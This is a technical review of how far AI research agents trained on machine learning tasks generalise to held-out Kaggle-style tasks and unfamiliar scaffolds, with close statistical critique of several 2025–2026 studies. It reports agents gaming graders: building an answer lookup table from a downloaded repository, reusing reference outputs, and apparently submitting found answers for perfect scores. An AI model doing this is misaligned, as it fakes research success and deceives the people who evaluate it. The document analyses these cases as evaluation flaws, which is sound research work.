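# Generalisation in AI research agents: what gains on held-out tasks and unseen frameworks show

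## Research agents, scaffolds and the meanings of "held out"

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and revises its work over many steps to answer a research or machine learning engineering question. During 2025 and 2026, several groups trained such agents on collections of research tasks and reported that the agents also improved on tasks, subjects or surrounding software that the training did not include. If those gains reflect a general research skill, training on problems that need few resources and can be graded quickly could produce agents that help with open problems that need many more resources. That is much less likely if the agents learned something narrower.

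A test task counts as held out if the training being evaluated did not use it. This is a weak condition, because the base model (the model before that training) may already have been trained on web text that includes the task, and the test may share its format, tools and scoring rules with the training tasks.

### A run on a Kaggle task

Many of the tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 finished competitions into an offline benchmark. Each task has the competition's description, dataset, grading code and a snapshot of the human leaderboard. The agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. A program compares the file with labels the agent never sees and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal at roughly the rank where Kaggle would have. Results are usually reported as the share of attempts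 that win any medal. For the best system, this share rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026, according to *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) shows part of a run on one of these competitions, where the task is to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. The agent had already trained SchNet, a neural network for molecules, with good results. Because the competition computes the error separately for each type of atom pair, the agent next trained a separate model for each type. Then it added a second prediction target, the electric charge on each atom, and the score got worse. The logs showed that training had used only 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed and that the error was still falling. So the agent kept the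 idea and trained a larger model for longer, which reached bronze. It then borrowed a data-preparation step from a much weaker solution, which raised the result to silver and finally gold.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalise this loop in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. At step t, the model receives a history hₜ, which contains the task description, the list of tools and every earlier action and result. It produces an action aₜ, usually code, with probability π_θ(aₜ | hₜ). The computer runs the code and returns an observation oₜ, such as an error message or a score. The action and observation join the history, and the loop repeats until the agent submits or runs out of steps.

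### Weights and scaffold

In that notation, θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and stay fixed during a run. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Many papers call it a harness or framework. In the molecular run, the model wrote the code and interpreted the logs, while the scaffold chose which earlier solution to build on, ran eight workers in parallel and prevented access to the scoring labels.

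A score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, under three scaffolds, and it won medals on 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts. AIDE, the best of the three, was built for Kaggle and kept prompting the model to improve until time ran out, whereas the two general-purpose scaffolds often let it stop early, sometimes within minutes. Zhou and colleagues found a similar spread for the small open model Qwen3-14B before they trained it: 18.2%, 27.3% or 9.1% of tasks, depending on the scaffold.

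The strongest models now depend less on their scaffold. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested several models under different scaffolds, with the same hardware and a 24-hour limit. Letting the model read files and run code directly made by far the largest difference. A single session with a few simple tools matched or beat four elaborate published scaffolds on every frontier model. An elaborate scaffold came out ahead only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and the confidence intervals for the medal rates overlapped. Most of the training experiments use small models, so the scaffold still matters a good deal in those experiments.

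*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) distinguishes scaffolding that works anywhere, such as a command line and a file system, from scaffolding that a developer has tailored to one family of environments. This distinction matters for claims about unseen scaffolds because a scaffold such as AIDE may be unfamiliar to a newly trained model, yet it gives both the base model and the trained model a good deal of Kaggle procedure.

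Developers change the weights in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded solutions. Zhou and colleagues had Claude-4.5-Sonnet work through 60 tasks and trained Qwen3 models on the transcripts. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on rewards earned by its own attempts. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the model attempts each task four times, and each attempt's reward rᵢ is converted to an advantage, (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of those four rewards. Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If all four attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, so Zhou and colleagues award partial credit. The maximum reward is 1.0, of which correct use of reasoning tags earns 0.1 and a valid output file earns 0.3. The remaining 0.6 depends on passing the human median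 and the three medal thresholds, so an agent can earn 0.4 without beating the median competitor.

### What can be new at test time

The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines a generalisable agent as one that keeps performing well across instructions, tasks, environments and domains, especially those that differ from its fine-tuning data. For research agents, that list should also include the grader and the answer, because either can stay the same while everything else looks new.

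| New element | What differs from training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The particular data, within a familiar task | A fresh test split of a competition from the training set |
| Task | The question and its dataset | A competition absent from the training set |
| Subject domain | The field the question belongs to | Molecules, after training on photographs |
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory or control loop | An unfamiliar coding assistant around the same model |
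| Environment and actions | What the agent can observe and do | A simulated household, after training in a simulated web shop |
| Grader | How an output becomes a score | A human referee, after training against an accuracy metric |
| Answer | Whether a good solution existed when the model was trained | A research question nobody has settled |

A test can be new in one respect and unchanged in all the others. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a pipeline that turns Kaggle datasets into training tasks in the style of MLE-bench. The pipeline was deliberately designed to match the data layout, submission interface and agent workflow of the later evaluation. For a model trained this way, a competition absent from its training can be new only in its question and data. Anyone who then uses it as a base model starts with one already trained on the format.

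The scaffold can vary separately from the task. *Orchard* (2026), on software engineering agents, includes tests on other sets of tasks and a test on Kimi-CLI, a scaffold not used to collect the training data. Zhou and colleagues also change scaffolds after training.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish in-domain performance from cross-domain generalisation in RL. Tests of in-domain performance use held-out tasks from the training environment, while tests of cross-domain generalisation use environments that supplied no training tasks. They point out that much of the published evidence that RL generalises is in-domain. In their own cross-domain tests, one model gained 47.2 percentage points in the household simulator ALFWorld, where it trained, but its success in the shopping simulator WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.2%.

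### Held-in gain, held-out gain and their ratio

Write S(M, X) for the average score of model M on test set X, with B for the base model and T for the trained one. Three quantities follow:

- held-in gain = S(T, in) − S(B, in), measured where the model trained;
- held-out gain = S(T, out) − S(B, out), measured where it did not;
- transfer ratio = held-out gain ÷ held-in gain.

The ratio of held-out gain to held-in gain is a misleading measure of how much learning carries over. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with RL in one of five simulated environments at a time and tested it in all five. Training in ALFWorld produced a held-in gain of 78.62 points and an average held-out gain of 4.91, a ratio of 6%. Training on SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with search results, produced gains of 18.13 and 4.69, a ratio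 of 26%. The ratio for SearchQA is four times as high, even though the two held-out gains are nearly equal.

Nearly all the difference comes from the base model's starting scores. It scored only 13.19 in ALFWorld, which left room for a very large gain. In BabyAI, a grid world, it started at 61.83 and could gain at most 38.17 points. Floors and ceilings also distort held-out results. A model that scores 95 has little room to improve, and one that scores zero cannot get worse, so the score would not show any damage. Liu and colleagues left one environment out of part of their comparison because success there stayed near zero. Low starting scores also inflate percentage gains. Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of 100.7%, which amounts to six medals in 22 competitions instead of three.

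The average held-out gain of 4.91 points combines very different results, with a rise of 10.38 points in a crafting game and a fall of 0.16 on SearchQA.

### Rival explanations of a held-out gain

If a trained model beats its base model on tasks left out of training, it may have gained transferable research skill, meaning that it picks better experiments and interprets the results more accurately. The improvement could also come from better formatting and error recovery, recall of known solutions, fit to the grader, selection on test scores, or chance.

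Better formatting may explain part of a gain when the valid submission rate, the share of runs whose output the grader can score, rises along with the main result. When Zhou and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model with RL, valid submissions rose from 15 of 22 to all 22 and medals rose from three to six. Among valid submissions alone, the medal share rose much less, from 20% to 27%, though the seven extra tasks may have been harder. Recovering from a crash and writing the right columns are engineering abilities, but they are not the same as having better ideas. Formatting doesn't explain all of the paper's results, since the 8-billion-parameter model went from three medals to five after RL while producing one fewer valid submission.

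Contamination means that test tasks, their solutions or close discussion of them appear in something the model was trained on or can look up, which makes recall possible. Chan and colleagues looked for its effects in GPT-4o. They measured the model's familiarity with each competition's page and most popular discussion posts by the probability it assigned to their words, and found no correlation between familiarity and score. They also rewrote the descriptions to hide which competition each came from, and the medal rate barely changed, at 8.4% compared with 8.5% for the original descriptions. This is decent evidence about GPT-4o, although the model rarely won medals anyway, and Chan and colleagues decline to extend the finding to later models.

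A solution the base model has memorised is available both before and after the new training, so this contamination raises both scores and does not necessarily create a gain. It does so if training makes the solution easier to recall, for instance because the agent now keeps going for more attempts. Hambardzumyan and colleagues similarly acknowledge that extra iterations in a long search may simply raise the odds of recalling a public solution.

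An agent can also look up an answer during the run, which Jin and colleagues treat separately. A web search can return the winning write-up from the competition being used as the test, and excluding that competition by name still lets in later editions that reuse its solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found one case, on a financial question-answering task, in which the agent downloaded the original repository, built a lookup table from questions to answers and scored a perfect 1.0. Their audit raised integrity concerns about five of the 11 results that had beaten the published record.

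Fit to the grader means learning what earns points from a particular scoring procedure. In KernelBench, agents write code for graphics processors, and a program checks the code's correctness and speed. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had to block KernelBench solutions that reuse the reference output. An agent that learned such a trick in training would use it on every new task with the same grader, which would raise its held-out score.

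Selection on test scores happens when someone, or the agent itself, uses the test to pick the best of several results. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the same runs twice, once on the submission the agent would have chosen from its own validation data and once on the submission that did best on the hidden test. With three agents working in parallel and exchanging messages, the medal rate was 33.3% when validation data determined the choice and 53.0% when test scores did. For a single long session the gap was much smaller, 55.7% against 60.4%. Tam and colleagues return a graded score to the agent after each of 100 attempts and report the run's best score, which can only rise with more attempts. This is acceptable for comparing two scaffolds scored the same way, but it does not estimate how well an agent would do without that feedback. Developers can also select on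 test scores when they choose which checkpoint of a trained model to report. Liu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the last four checkpoints over three training runs.

Chance could explain the gain more easily than the percentages suggest. With 22 competitions, one medal is worth about 4.5 percentage points. The rise from three medals to six is most favourable to the trained model if it kept all three old medals and added three. Even then, only three tasks changed, and a two-sided sign test gives a probability of 0.25 that chance alone would produce a result this lopsided. Repeated runs would help, but they are expensive, and published MLE-bench results seldom use more than three per task.

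### Weights, methods and notes

Claims of transfer also differ in what is said to transfer. If it is the trained weights, the right comparison is between the trained model and its base model, with the same scaffold and budget and no extra notes.

The thing being tested may instead be a method the agent discovered. A chemist could apply the recipe from the molecular run (one network per type of atom pair, an extra charge target and longer training) to another dataset without the agent. Success there would show that the recipe is general, but not whether the agent could find another one.

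An agent can also carry forward notes and experience as text, with its weights unchanged. Jin and colleagues distilled written advice from the winning human solutions to 148 competitions and gave it to an agent facing 12 others, chosen so that none could have influenced the competitions behind the advice. The agent's normalised score rose by 123.9%. On an energy forecasting task, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, although none of the related competitions concerned energy. The agents in Tam and colleagues' study also write themselves lessons, but each new task starts with an empty library, so the lessons can't carry over between tasks.

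Experience from earlier tasks can also hurt an agent's performance. Rodionov let agents work through seven tutorial mazes before a target maze. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents built on GPT-5.5 at both levels of reasoning effort. For agents built on the stronger GPT-5.6-sol, the tutorials helped at the lower effort setting and had small, mixed effects at the higher one.

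## ML-Agent and ML-AutoResearch: training on some machine learning tasks, testing on others

*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai et al., 2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on nine machine learning tasks, then tested it on three of those nine and ten others. This is a good case to start with because both lists are short enough to compare by hand. Collecting the data and training the model cost about $323.

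The agent, also called ML-Agent, works in MLAgentBench, an older benchmark whose scaffold offers a short list of actions, such as inspecting a file, running a script or asking for an edit. Every task starts with a working script, which the agent tries to improve. ML-Agent describes each edit in a sentence or two, and another model writes the code. During data collection, this was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is more than four times ML-Agent's size. The tests kept the same environment settings.

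### Training one step at a time

Agents tend to propose the same few edits on every run, which gives RL little variety to learn from. Liu, Chai and colleagues therefore begin with what they call exploration-enriched fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini lists at least 100 possible improvements to a task's data, model or learning procedure, and a filter keeps the ten that differ most in meaning. For each recorded run, GPT-4o-mini gets task instructions that include one to three ideas drawn from these ten, and works on the task for up to 15 steps or 30 minutes. SFT on 10,000 such runs teaches Qwen2.5-7B the action format and a wider range of edits.

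RL comes next. Ordinary RL would have the model complete whole runs, which can take hours each. In step-wise RL, the program instead picks a moment from one of GPT-4o-mini's recorded runs, and the model chooses only the next action. Training maximises

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)], with s drawn from the recorded runs and a from π_θ(· | s),

where s is everything that has happened in the run so far. The reward R(s, a) depends on what the action does:

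- −1 if the action is invalid or the code fails;
- 0 if the action is valid but edits nothing, or if the run hits a limit such as running out of memory;
- (mₜ₊₁ − mₜ) / (m_best − m_init) if the edit runs successfully.

Here m is the task's metric, m_init is the starting script's score, and m_best is the best score a human has achieved. An edit that closes a tenth of the gap between m_init and m_best earns 0.1.

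This saves a lot of compute, but it only rewards edits that improve the score immediately. In the molecular run described earlier, step-wise RL would have penalised predicting each atom's charge, which made the score worse before it helped win a medal.

### Ten tasks that ML-Agent had not trained on

The reported score is the percentage improvement over the starting script, averaged over eight runs. The comparison model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard instruction-following version of the same model, run in the same scaffold.

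| Held-out task | Data type | Metric | Metric used in training? | Untrained model | ML-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying whales | Image | MAP@5 | No | 12.25 ± 31.63 | 72.89 ± 24.43 |
| Cleaning scanned documents | Image | RMSE | No | 2.10 ± 40.99 | 52.38 ± 10.07 |
| Classifying leaves | Image | Log loss | Yes | 2.52 ± 14.85 | 13.87 ± 20.39 |
| Matching patent phrases | Tabular | Correlation | No | 3.75 ± 2.82 | 12.96 ± 8.16 |
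| Scoring essays | Text | Weighted kappa | No | 1.23 ± 1.11 | 1.91 ± 1.24 |
| Identifying authors | Text | Log loss | Yes | −0.46 ± 3.94 | 1.76 ± 5.39 |
| Detecting insults | Text | Accuracy | Yes | 0.51 ± 0.43 | 1.74 ± 0.97 |
| Telling icebergs from ships | Image | Log loss | Yes | −6.32 ± 8.68 | 1.41 ± 8.16 |
| Predicting from a synthetic table | Tabular | Accuracy | Yes | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.02 |
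| Detecting toxic comments | Text | AUC | Yes | −0.06 ± 0.15 | 0.01 ± 0.04 |

ML-Agent's average is higher than the untrained model's on all ten tasks. If training had made no difference, the probability of all ten differences favouring the same model would be about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation for the direction of the effect. ML-Agent averages 15.9% and the untrained model 1.6%, but the whale and document tasks account for 77% of that difference. On the other eight tasks, the average difference is about four points. If the ± figures are standard deviations, five of the ten differences are at least three standard errors and the other five are under two. These figures come from repeated runs of one trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

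With so few held-out tasks, a single task can change which model has the higher average. ML-Agent averages 15.9% and GPT-5 in the same scaffold averages 14.9%, but GPT-5 is behind only because it averaged −45.6% on the leaves task. Without that task, GPT-5 leads by 21.7% to 16.1%.

The held-out tasks have a lot in common with the training tasks. All ten come from MLE-bench, as do four of the nine training tasks. Every data type in the table appears in training, as do the metrics for six of the ten tasks. Yet gains average 35.0% on the four tasks with new metrics and only 3.2% on the six with familiar ones, whereas a model that had mainly learned recipes for particular kinds of task should gain most where the overlap is greatest. ML-Agent also barely improves on the untrained model at essay scoring, even though one of the training tasks is to grade student essays. Differences in room for improvement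 probably explain some of this pattern, since even GPT-5 never gained more than 0.35% on toxic comments.

More likely, ML-Agent learned a way of working that suits almost any task in this scaffold. In one run on the scanned documents, it changed the learning rate, the training time and the optimiser one at a time, and the error fell to 0.084. When it then cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, the error rose to 0.262, so it restored the previous rate. These are standard adjustments to a neural network, and they had plenty of room to help because the starting script trained for only five passes over the data. Liu, Chai and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes submitted after one edit or none.

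Part of the improvement comes from learning to issue valid actions. Removing the format component of the reward reduced the improvement on the whales task from 72.9% to 2.8%. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with RL but without the initial fine-tuning, it improved by about 13% on the held-in tasks and got about 12% worse on the held-out ones.

Five other held-out tasks include audio recordings and financial time series, which are absent from the training tasks. ML-Agent beat the untrained model on all five, but it improved on the starting script by less than 1% on three and fell slightly below it on a fourth. Training therefore still helped on unfamiliar kinds of data, but without the large improvements seen earlier.

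### Hundreds of tasks written by GPT-5

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) replaced the short list with a pipeline that writes tasks. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics and searched Hugging Face's public datasets for a suitable one for each topic that needed data. This left 914 candidates. GPT-5 then wrote a task description, a simple baseline solution and a grading script for each, and attempted the task once to check that everything ran. If something failed, it repaired the code or started again, and 555 environments eventually passed.

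GPT-5 next attempted each task up to 256 times. The main filter discarded runs that failed to beat the baseline or were too long for the student models, leaving about 17,000. Cai and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on these runs. The students had no RL stage, so they learned by imitating GPT-5's successful runs.

The main test is MLGym, an environment that Nathani, Madaan and colleagues (2025) introduced for training and testing research agents. Its 13 tasks range from image classification to game theory. Cai and colleagues also used tasks from MLAgentBench and a benchmark called AutoResearch, where the agent adjusts the training script of a small language model.

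MLGym combines its task results into a single score, AUP, the area under a performance profile. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) uses the same measure and explains how it is calculated. Each task gives a ratio, which is the best method's score divided by the score of the method being assessed, or the inverse for a metric where lower is better. The profile ρ(τ) is the share of tasks on which the logarithm of that ratio is at most τ, and AUP is the area under ρ. A method with a high AUP is close to the best on many tasks. Because the ratios depend on the best method in the comparison, an AUP value is meaningful only within that comparison. For example, the untrained 14B model averages 0.929 in one of Cai and colleagues' comparisons and 1.082 in another, over the same three evaluation seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices).

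| Test | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLGym AUP, one trained model per size | 0.911 → 0.963 (+5.7%) | 0.892 → 0.973 (+9.1%) | 0.929 → 0.984 (+5.9%) |
| MLGym AUP, three separately trained models per size | Not reported | 0.871 → 0.910 (+4.4%) | 0.904 → 0.940 (+4.0%) |
| MLAgentBench, normalised score | 0.000 → 0.101 | 0.044 → 0.215 | 0.126 → 0.420 |

The second row is the most informative because Cai and colleagues repeated the training itself with different seeds. The gain at 8B is less than half the 9.1% gain in the original comparison. The trained models' scores vary by ±0.040 at 8B and ±0.035 at 14B, about as much as the gains. If those are standard deviations over three models, each gain is only about one and a half standard errors.

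The MLAgentBench gains are larger but vary between seeds, with the trained 8B model scoring 0.425, 0.219 and 0 on three seeds. On AutoResearch, the trained models improved the language model's loss by about 5% over the baselines, usually with their first proposal.

### Valid runs and perfect scores

Most of the improvement on MLGym comes from more runs finishing with a valid result. After training, the number of valid runs rose from 21 to 38 out of 39 for the 8B model, and from 29 to 38 for the 14B model. Untrained models often repeated an ineffective edit until they ran out of turns, while trained models mostly did not. On the eight tasks where both the untrained and trained 14B models always produced a valid result, the trained model did better on five and worse on three.

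Some of the valid results are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trained 8B and 14B models each have two valid runs out of three and a mean accuracy of 0.667 with the invalid run counted as zero, so both valid runs must have scored 100%. The 14B model's reported means and spreads also imply two perfect runs out of three on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and two on image captioning. A perfect captioning score requires captions that match human-written ones essentially word for word, which an agent won't produce by describing the pictures honestly. The agents most likely found the answers and submitted them.

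They may have learned this in training. Cai and colleagues print a sample environment in which the task is to answer questions from a public dataset. The baseline and the grading script load the same split, with the answers included, so an agent could copy the answers into its submission and get full marks. If GPT-5 did this, the filter would have kept the run as a success, and by imitating it the students would have learned to satisfy the grader rather than to do research.

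### What the overlap audit rules out

Cai and colleagues checked whether their synthetic tasks resembled the test tasks and found no eight-word sequence that appeared in both. They then compared the meanings of the task descriptions using an embedding model, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured the similarity of two lists u and v by the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Six of the 555 synthetic tasks (1.1%) had a similarity above 0.60 to a test task, always one from MLGym, and none exceeded 0.70. These six tasks supplied less than 0.9% of the training data.

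*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used the same embedding model to search the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, items that match a test question in substance but not in wording. Among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 60% to 85% were duplicates, and at the low end of the range almost none were. ML-AutoResearch had no pairs above 0.70, which is therefore decent evidence against near-copies, although the thresholds may differ for long task descriptions. The word-sequence check adds very little, because no standard filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

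They also measured how such overlap affects scores. Training on rewritten versions of half the murder mysteries in a reasoning benchmark raised accuracy on the other half from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Accuracy on a related benchmark didn't improve, but this is a weak control because the model was near chance on it. Training on the most similar non-duplicate texts had almost no effect. This partly supports ML-AutoResearch, because it suggests that a shared topic alone would not produce the gains. But the murder mystery result also shows that a model can improve a great deal on unseen items from one benchmark without improving elsewhere. The synthetic environments all run inside MLGym, with the same commands and the same kind of baseline to beat, so some of the MLGym gain may come from familiarity with that format. The other two benchmarks are better evidence of whether the gains extend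 beyond it.

The audit could also miss shared solutions, because it compared names and descriptions, whereas the agent learns from code and results. A task about diseased leaves and another about clothing can have very different descriptions but the same best solution, such as fine-tuning a pretrained image network on slightly altered copies of the pictures. Training and test tasks may also share datasets. GPT-5's prompt for proposing tasks includes CIFAR-10 and the film-review dataset IMDb as examples. Both are test datasets in MLAgentBench, where they account for 70% of the trained 14B model's score. The audit doesn't show whether any of the 555 environments used them.

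Comparing synthetic tasks with test tasks also does not show what Qwen3 saw in pretraining. Many public tutorials cover CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and house-price prediction. On Fashion-MNIST, the untrained models made no valid submission in nine attempts, so training that teaches an agent to make valid submissions could let it use a solution it already knew. Measuring how often this happens would require comparing agents that had seen the solution with agents that had not.

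### Nine training tasks and several hundred

Nine training tasks are too few to include a close relative of every test task, so ML-Agent's consistent improvement suggests that it learned something fairly general, even if that is mostly to produce valid actions and persist. Liu, Chai and colleagues also varied the number of tasks used in RL. With zero, three, six and nine tasks, the average held-out improvement was about 0%, 3%, 6% and 16%. They conclude that more diverse training tasks improve generalisation. But ten of the sixteen points came with the increase from six to nine tasks, and two held-out tasks, whales and scanned documents, contribute 12.5 points to the final average. The jump could come from better results on those two tasks, or from which three training tasks were added last.

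Several hundred environments could in principle support a much broader claim. However, only 360 of the 555 could supply training data when the filter kept only successful runs, because GPT-5 never beat the baseline on the rest. Cai and colleagues' experiments vary the teacher, the filter and the amount of data, but do not compare training on many environments with training on few. One experiment used Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-5 to generate runs on the same environments. Training on about 2,100 of these runs produced gains of 3.0% for the 8B model and 3.2% for the 14B model, not far below the gains from 17,000 GPT-5 runs.

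A larger training set also makes it harder to establish that a test is new. A reader can easily spot the two essay-grading tasks when there are only nine training tasks, but checking 555 for overlap requires searching the datasets, grading scripts and recorded solutions as well as the descriptions. The evidence of breadth comes from about 20 test tasks, most of them standard machine learning exercises, no matter how many environments go into training. For now, ML-Agent offers the cleaner evidence of transfer, despite training on far fewer tasks.

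## SandMLE: unseen Kaggle tasks and unseen scaffolds

RL for research agents takes a lot of time and compute because every attempt involves running real experiments. ML-Agent avoids this by rewarding single steps, and ML-AutoResearch uses no RL. SandMLE, which Zhou and colleagues at Meta published in April 2026, applies RL to whole attempts but shrinks the experiments. They trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters in one scaffold, ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. They then tested the models on real Kaggle competitions, in ReAct and in three scaffolds not used in training.

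### Why small datasets make RL affordable

Running code for one training task takes at most N × T × c, where N is the number of attempts, T the maximum number of steps per attempt and c the average time per run. SandMLE uses four attempts of up to 20 steps. The MLE-bench tasks that Zhou and colleagues started from average about four million samples each, and code written by Gemini 2.5 Flash took 196 seconds to run on them. At that speed, four full-length attempts at one task could take 4.4 hours, and a single pass through SandMLE's 848 training tasks could take 154 days on one machine. The synthetic tasks have only 50 to 200 samples, and Gemini's code ran on them in 14 seconds, so the same pass would take at most 11 days.

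Training on small samples of the real datasets would save time too, but it would change the test sets, so scores could not be compared with the human leaderboards. It would also leave only 60 tasks to train on.

### From animal photographs to damaged roads

SandMLE generates its tasks from 60 seed tasks, using language models in four roles. The first, the "data strategist", removes a seed's subject matter and keeps its structure. For example, one seed task is to identify the species of animal in a photograph, which is structurally an image classification problem with 23 classes, a few very common and most rare. The strategist applied this structure to photographs of road damage taken from moving vehicles, and added motion blur to make the task harder.

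The strategist also writes a hidden rule of the form l = f(z) + ε, which calculates each label l from features z plus noise ε. In the road task, the damage's severity depends on the contrast and the proportion of pixels on an edge. The blur gets worse from frame to frame and causes some minor damage to be labelled "intact". A second role writes a program that draws the 147 images, applies the rule and runs a few simple models for comparison. The third writes the grader, and the fourth writes a task description modelled on the seed's.

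Of 1,200 draft tasks, 912 passed the automatic checks. Zhou and colleagues trained on 848 of these and kept 64 for validation. The last check requires the gold, silver, bronze and median thresholds to be in the right order, and the gold threshold to beat a file of random predictions. The lower thresholds don't have to beat that file, so random predictions might earn part of the reward on some tasks. Still, the tasks separate strong models from weak ones. On a sample of 64 tasks, Claude-4.5-Sonnet won 93% of its comparisons with three other models, and GPT-4o-mini won 26%.

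The reward follows the result tiers of MLE-bench. On top of the 0.4 for correct tags and a valid file, passing the median threshold adds 0.1, bronze 0.2, silver 0.2 and gold 0.1. The tiers have the same names as in MLE-bench but different meanings, because no humans have competed on the synthetic tasks. The thresholds suggested in the prompt are the score for always guessing the most common class for median, the score of a linear regression for bronze, and the score of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for silver. In MLE-bench, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10% of a competition with at least 1,000 teams, or the top 40% of one with fewer than 250.

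### How new the test competitions are

Chan and colleagues sorted the 75 MLE-bench competitions by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The Low split has 22 competitions that should take under two hours, Medium has 38 that should take two to ten, and High has 15 that should take longer. Another seven competitions form a development split. Zhou and colleagues used the 60 competitions in the Medium, High and development splits as seeds and tested on the Low split, known as MLE-bench-Lite.

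The test competitions are new, but their format and scoring resemble those used in training. In both, the agent reads a Kaggle-style description, trains a model and writes submission.csv, and similar tiers determine the result. Some test subjects are also close to those of the seed competitions. For example, one seed comes from a competition on toxic online comments, and the test includes an earlier competition on the same subject. However, the pipeline replaces the seed's subject and data before training.

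The test is quite demanding in scale. During training, each run of the agent's code had to finish within 90 seconds on a dataset of about 150 samples. In the real competitions, the agent could run code for up to four hours at a time, and one competition has 116 gigabytes of medical images. Habits that work on 150 samples, such as relying on a few hand-made features, could easily fail on tasks of that size.

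### Three medals become six

The table shows medals won on the 22 test competitions in the ReAct scaffold, with valid submissions in brackets. The "SFT" models were trained to imitate Claude's transcripts from the 60 seed tasks, and the "RL" models were trained on the synthetic tasks.

| Model | Base | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 3 (15) | 3 (16) | 5 (14) | 5 (20) |
| 14B | 4 (16) | 4 (16) | 5 (17) | 6 (21) |
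| 30B | 3 (15) | 5 (17) | 6 (22) | 6 (20) |

Zhou and colleagues report that RL improved on the base models by 66.9%, 24.7% and 100.7%, which amounts to two, one and three more medals. The last gain, from three medals to six, is exactly 100%, and the extra 0.7 comes from dividing rounded percentages. Claude-4.5-Sonnet won seven medals in the same scaffold. The best MLE-bench systems of early 2026, built on much larger models and more elaborate scaffolds, won medals in about 80% or more of these competitions.

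Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.46 for the 30B result, so if training had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear nearly half the time. This test treats the two sets of 22 results as unrelated, although they come from the same competitions. Pairing them by competition gives a p-value of 0.25 at the lowest, as calculated earlier, and 0.51 if the trained model lost all three old medals and won six others. Zhou and colleagues don't report which competitions produced the medals.

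The gap between RL and SFT is even smaller at 30B. Imitating Claude on 60 tasks raised the model from three medals to five, and RL on 848 synthetic tasks raised it to six. The paper's text puts the SFT model at 13.6%, the same as the base model, but the results table puts it at 22.7%, which matches the reported 20.3% advantage of RL over SFT. The table also has an error in the row for the 14B base model, where the bronze, silver and gold medals add up to six but the stated total is four. The correct total is almost certainly four, because only four of the model's submissions beat the median. If it were six, RL would have made the 14B model worse.

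The reward design seems to matter. Zhou and colleagues also trained each model with rewards given only for correct tags and a gold result. Those models won three, four and three medals, the same as their base models. When gold is the only target, all four attempts in most groups probably fail, which leaves the model little to learn from.

### How much another run could change

All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/22, which is consistent with a single run per competition. Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs because agents' results vary a lot from run to run. In their tests, GPT-4o under AIDE won medals on 18.55% of attempts at these 22 competitions, with a standard error of 1.26 percentage points over 36 runs. The standard deviation of a single run is therefore 1.26 × √36, or about 7.6 points, which is 1.7 medals. If the Qwen3 models vary as much, the difference between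 two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.4 medals, so a gap of three medals would not be unusual.

With ten runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their average medal counts would fall to about 0.7, so a true gap of three medals would be easy to detect. Zhou and colleagues' runs may vary less than GPT-4o's because they tested at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word. More runs would also allow a comparison on each competition, as Brilliantov and colleagues do for scaffolds. But extra runs wouldn't show whether the gain extends beyond these 22 competitions, or whether a second round of SandMLE training would reproduce it.

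Several of the 22 are also poor measures of skill. Chan and colleagues list known faults, including a competition about requests for free pizza whose data contains a field that reveals the answer. On three others, the leaderboard is so crowded that the median and top scores are nearly the same. *MLE-Dojo* tested eight models on most of these competitions. On one of the crowded three, their average result was level with the top of the human leaderboard, and on another task, detecting insults, they beat 99.5% of competitors on average. The eight ranged from GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so almost any working submission to these two competitions probably wins a medal. An agent can therefore win more medals there by learning to submit valid files more often, without finding better solutions.

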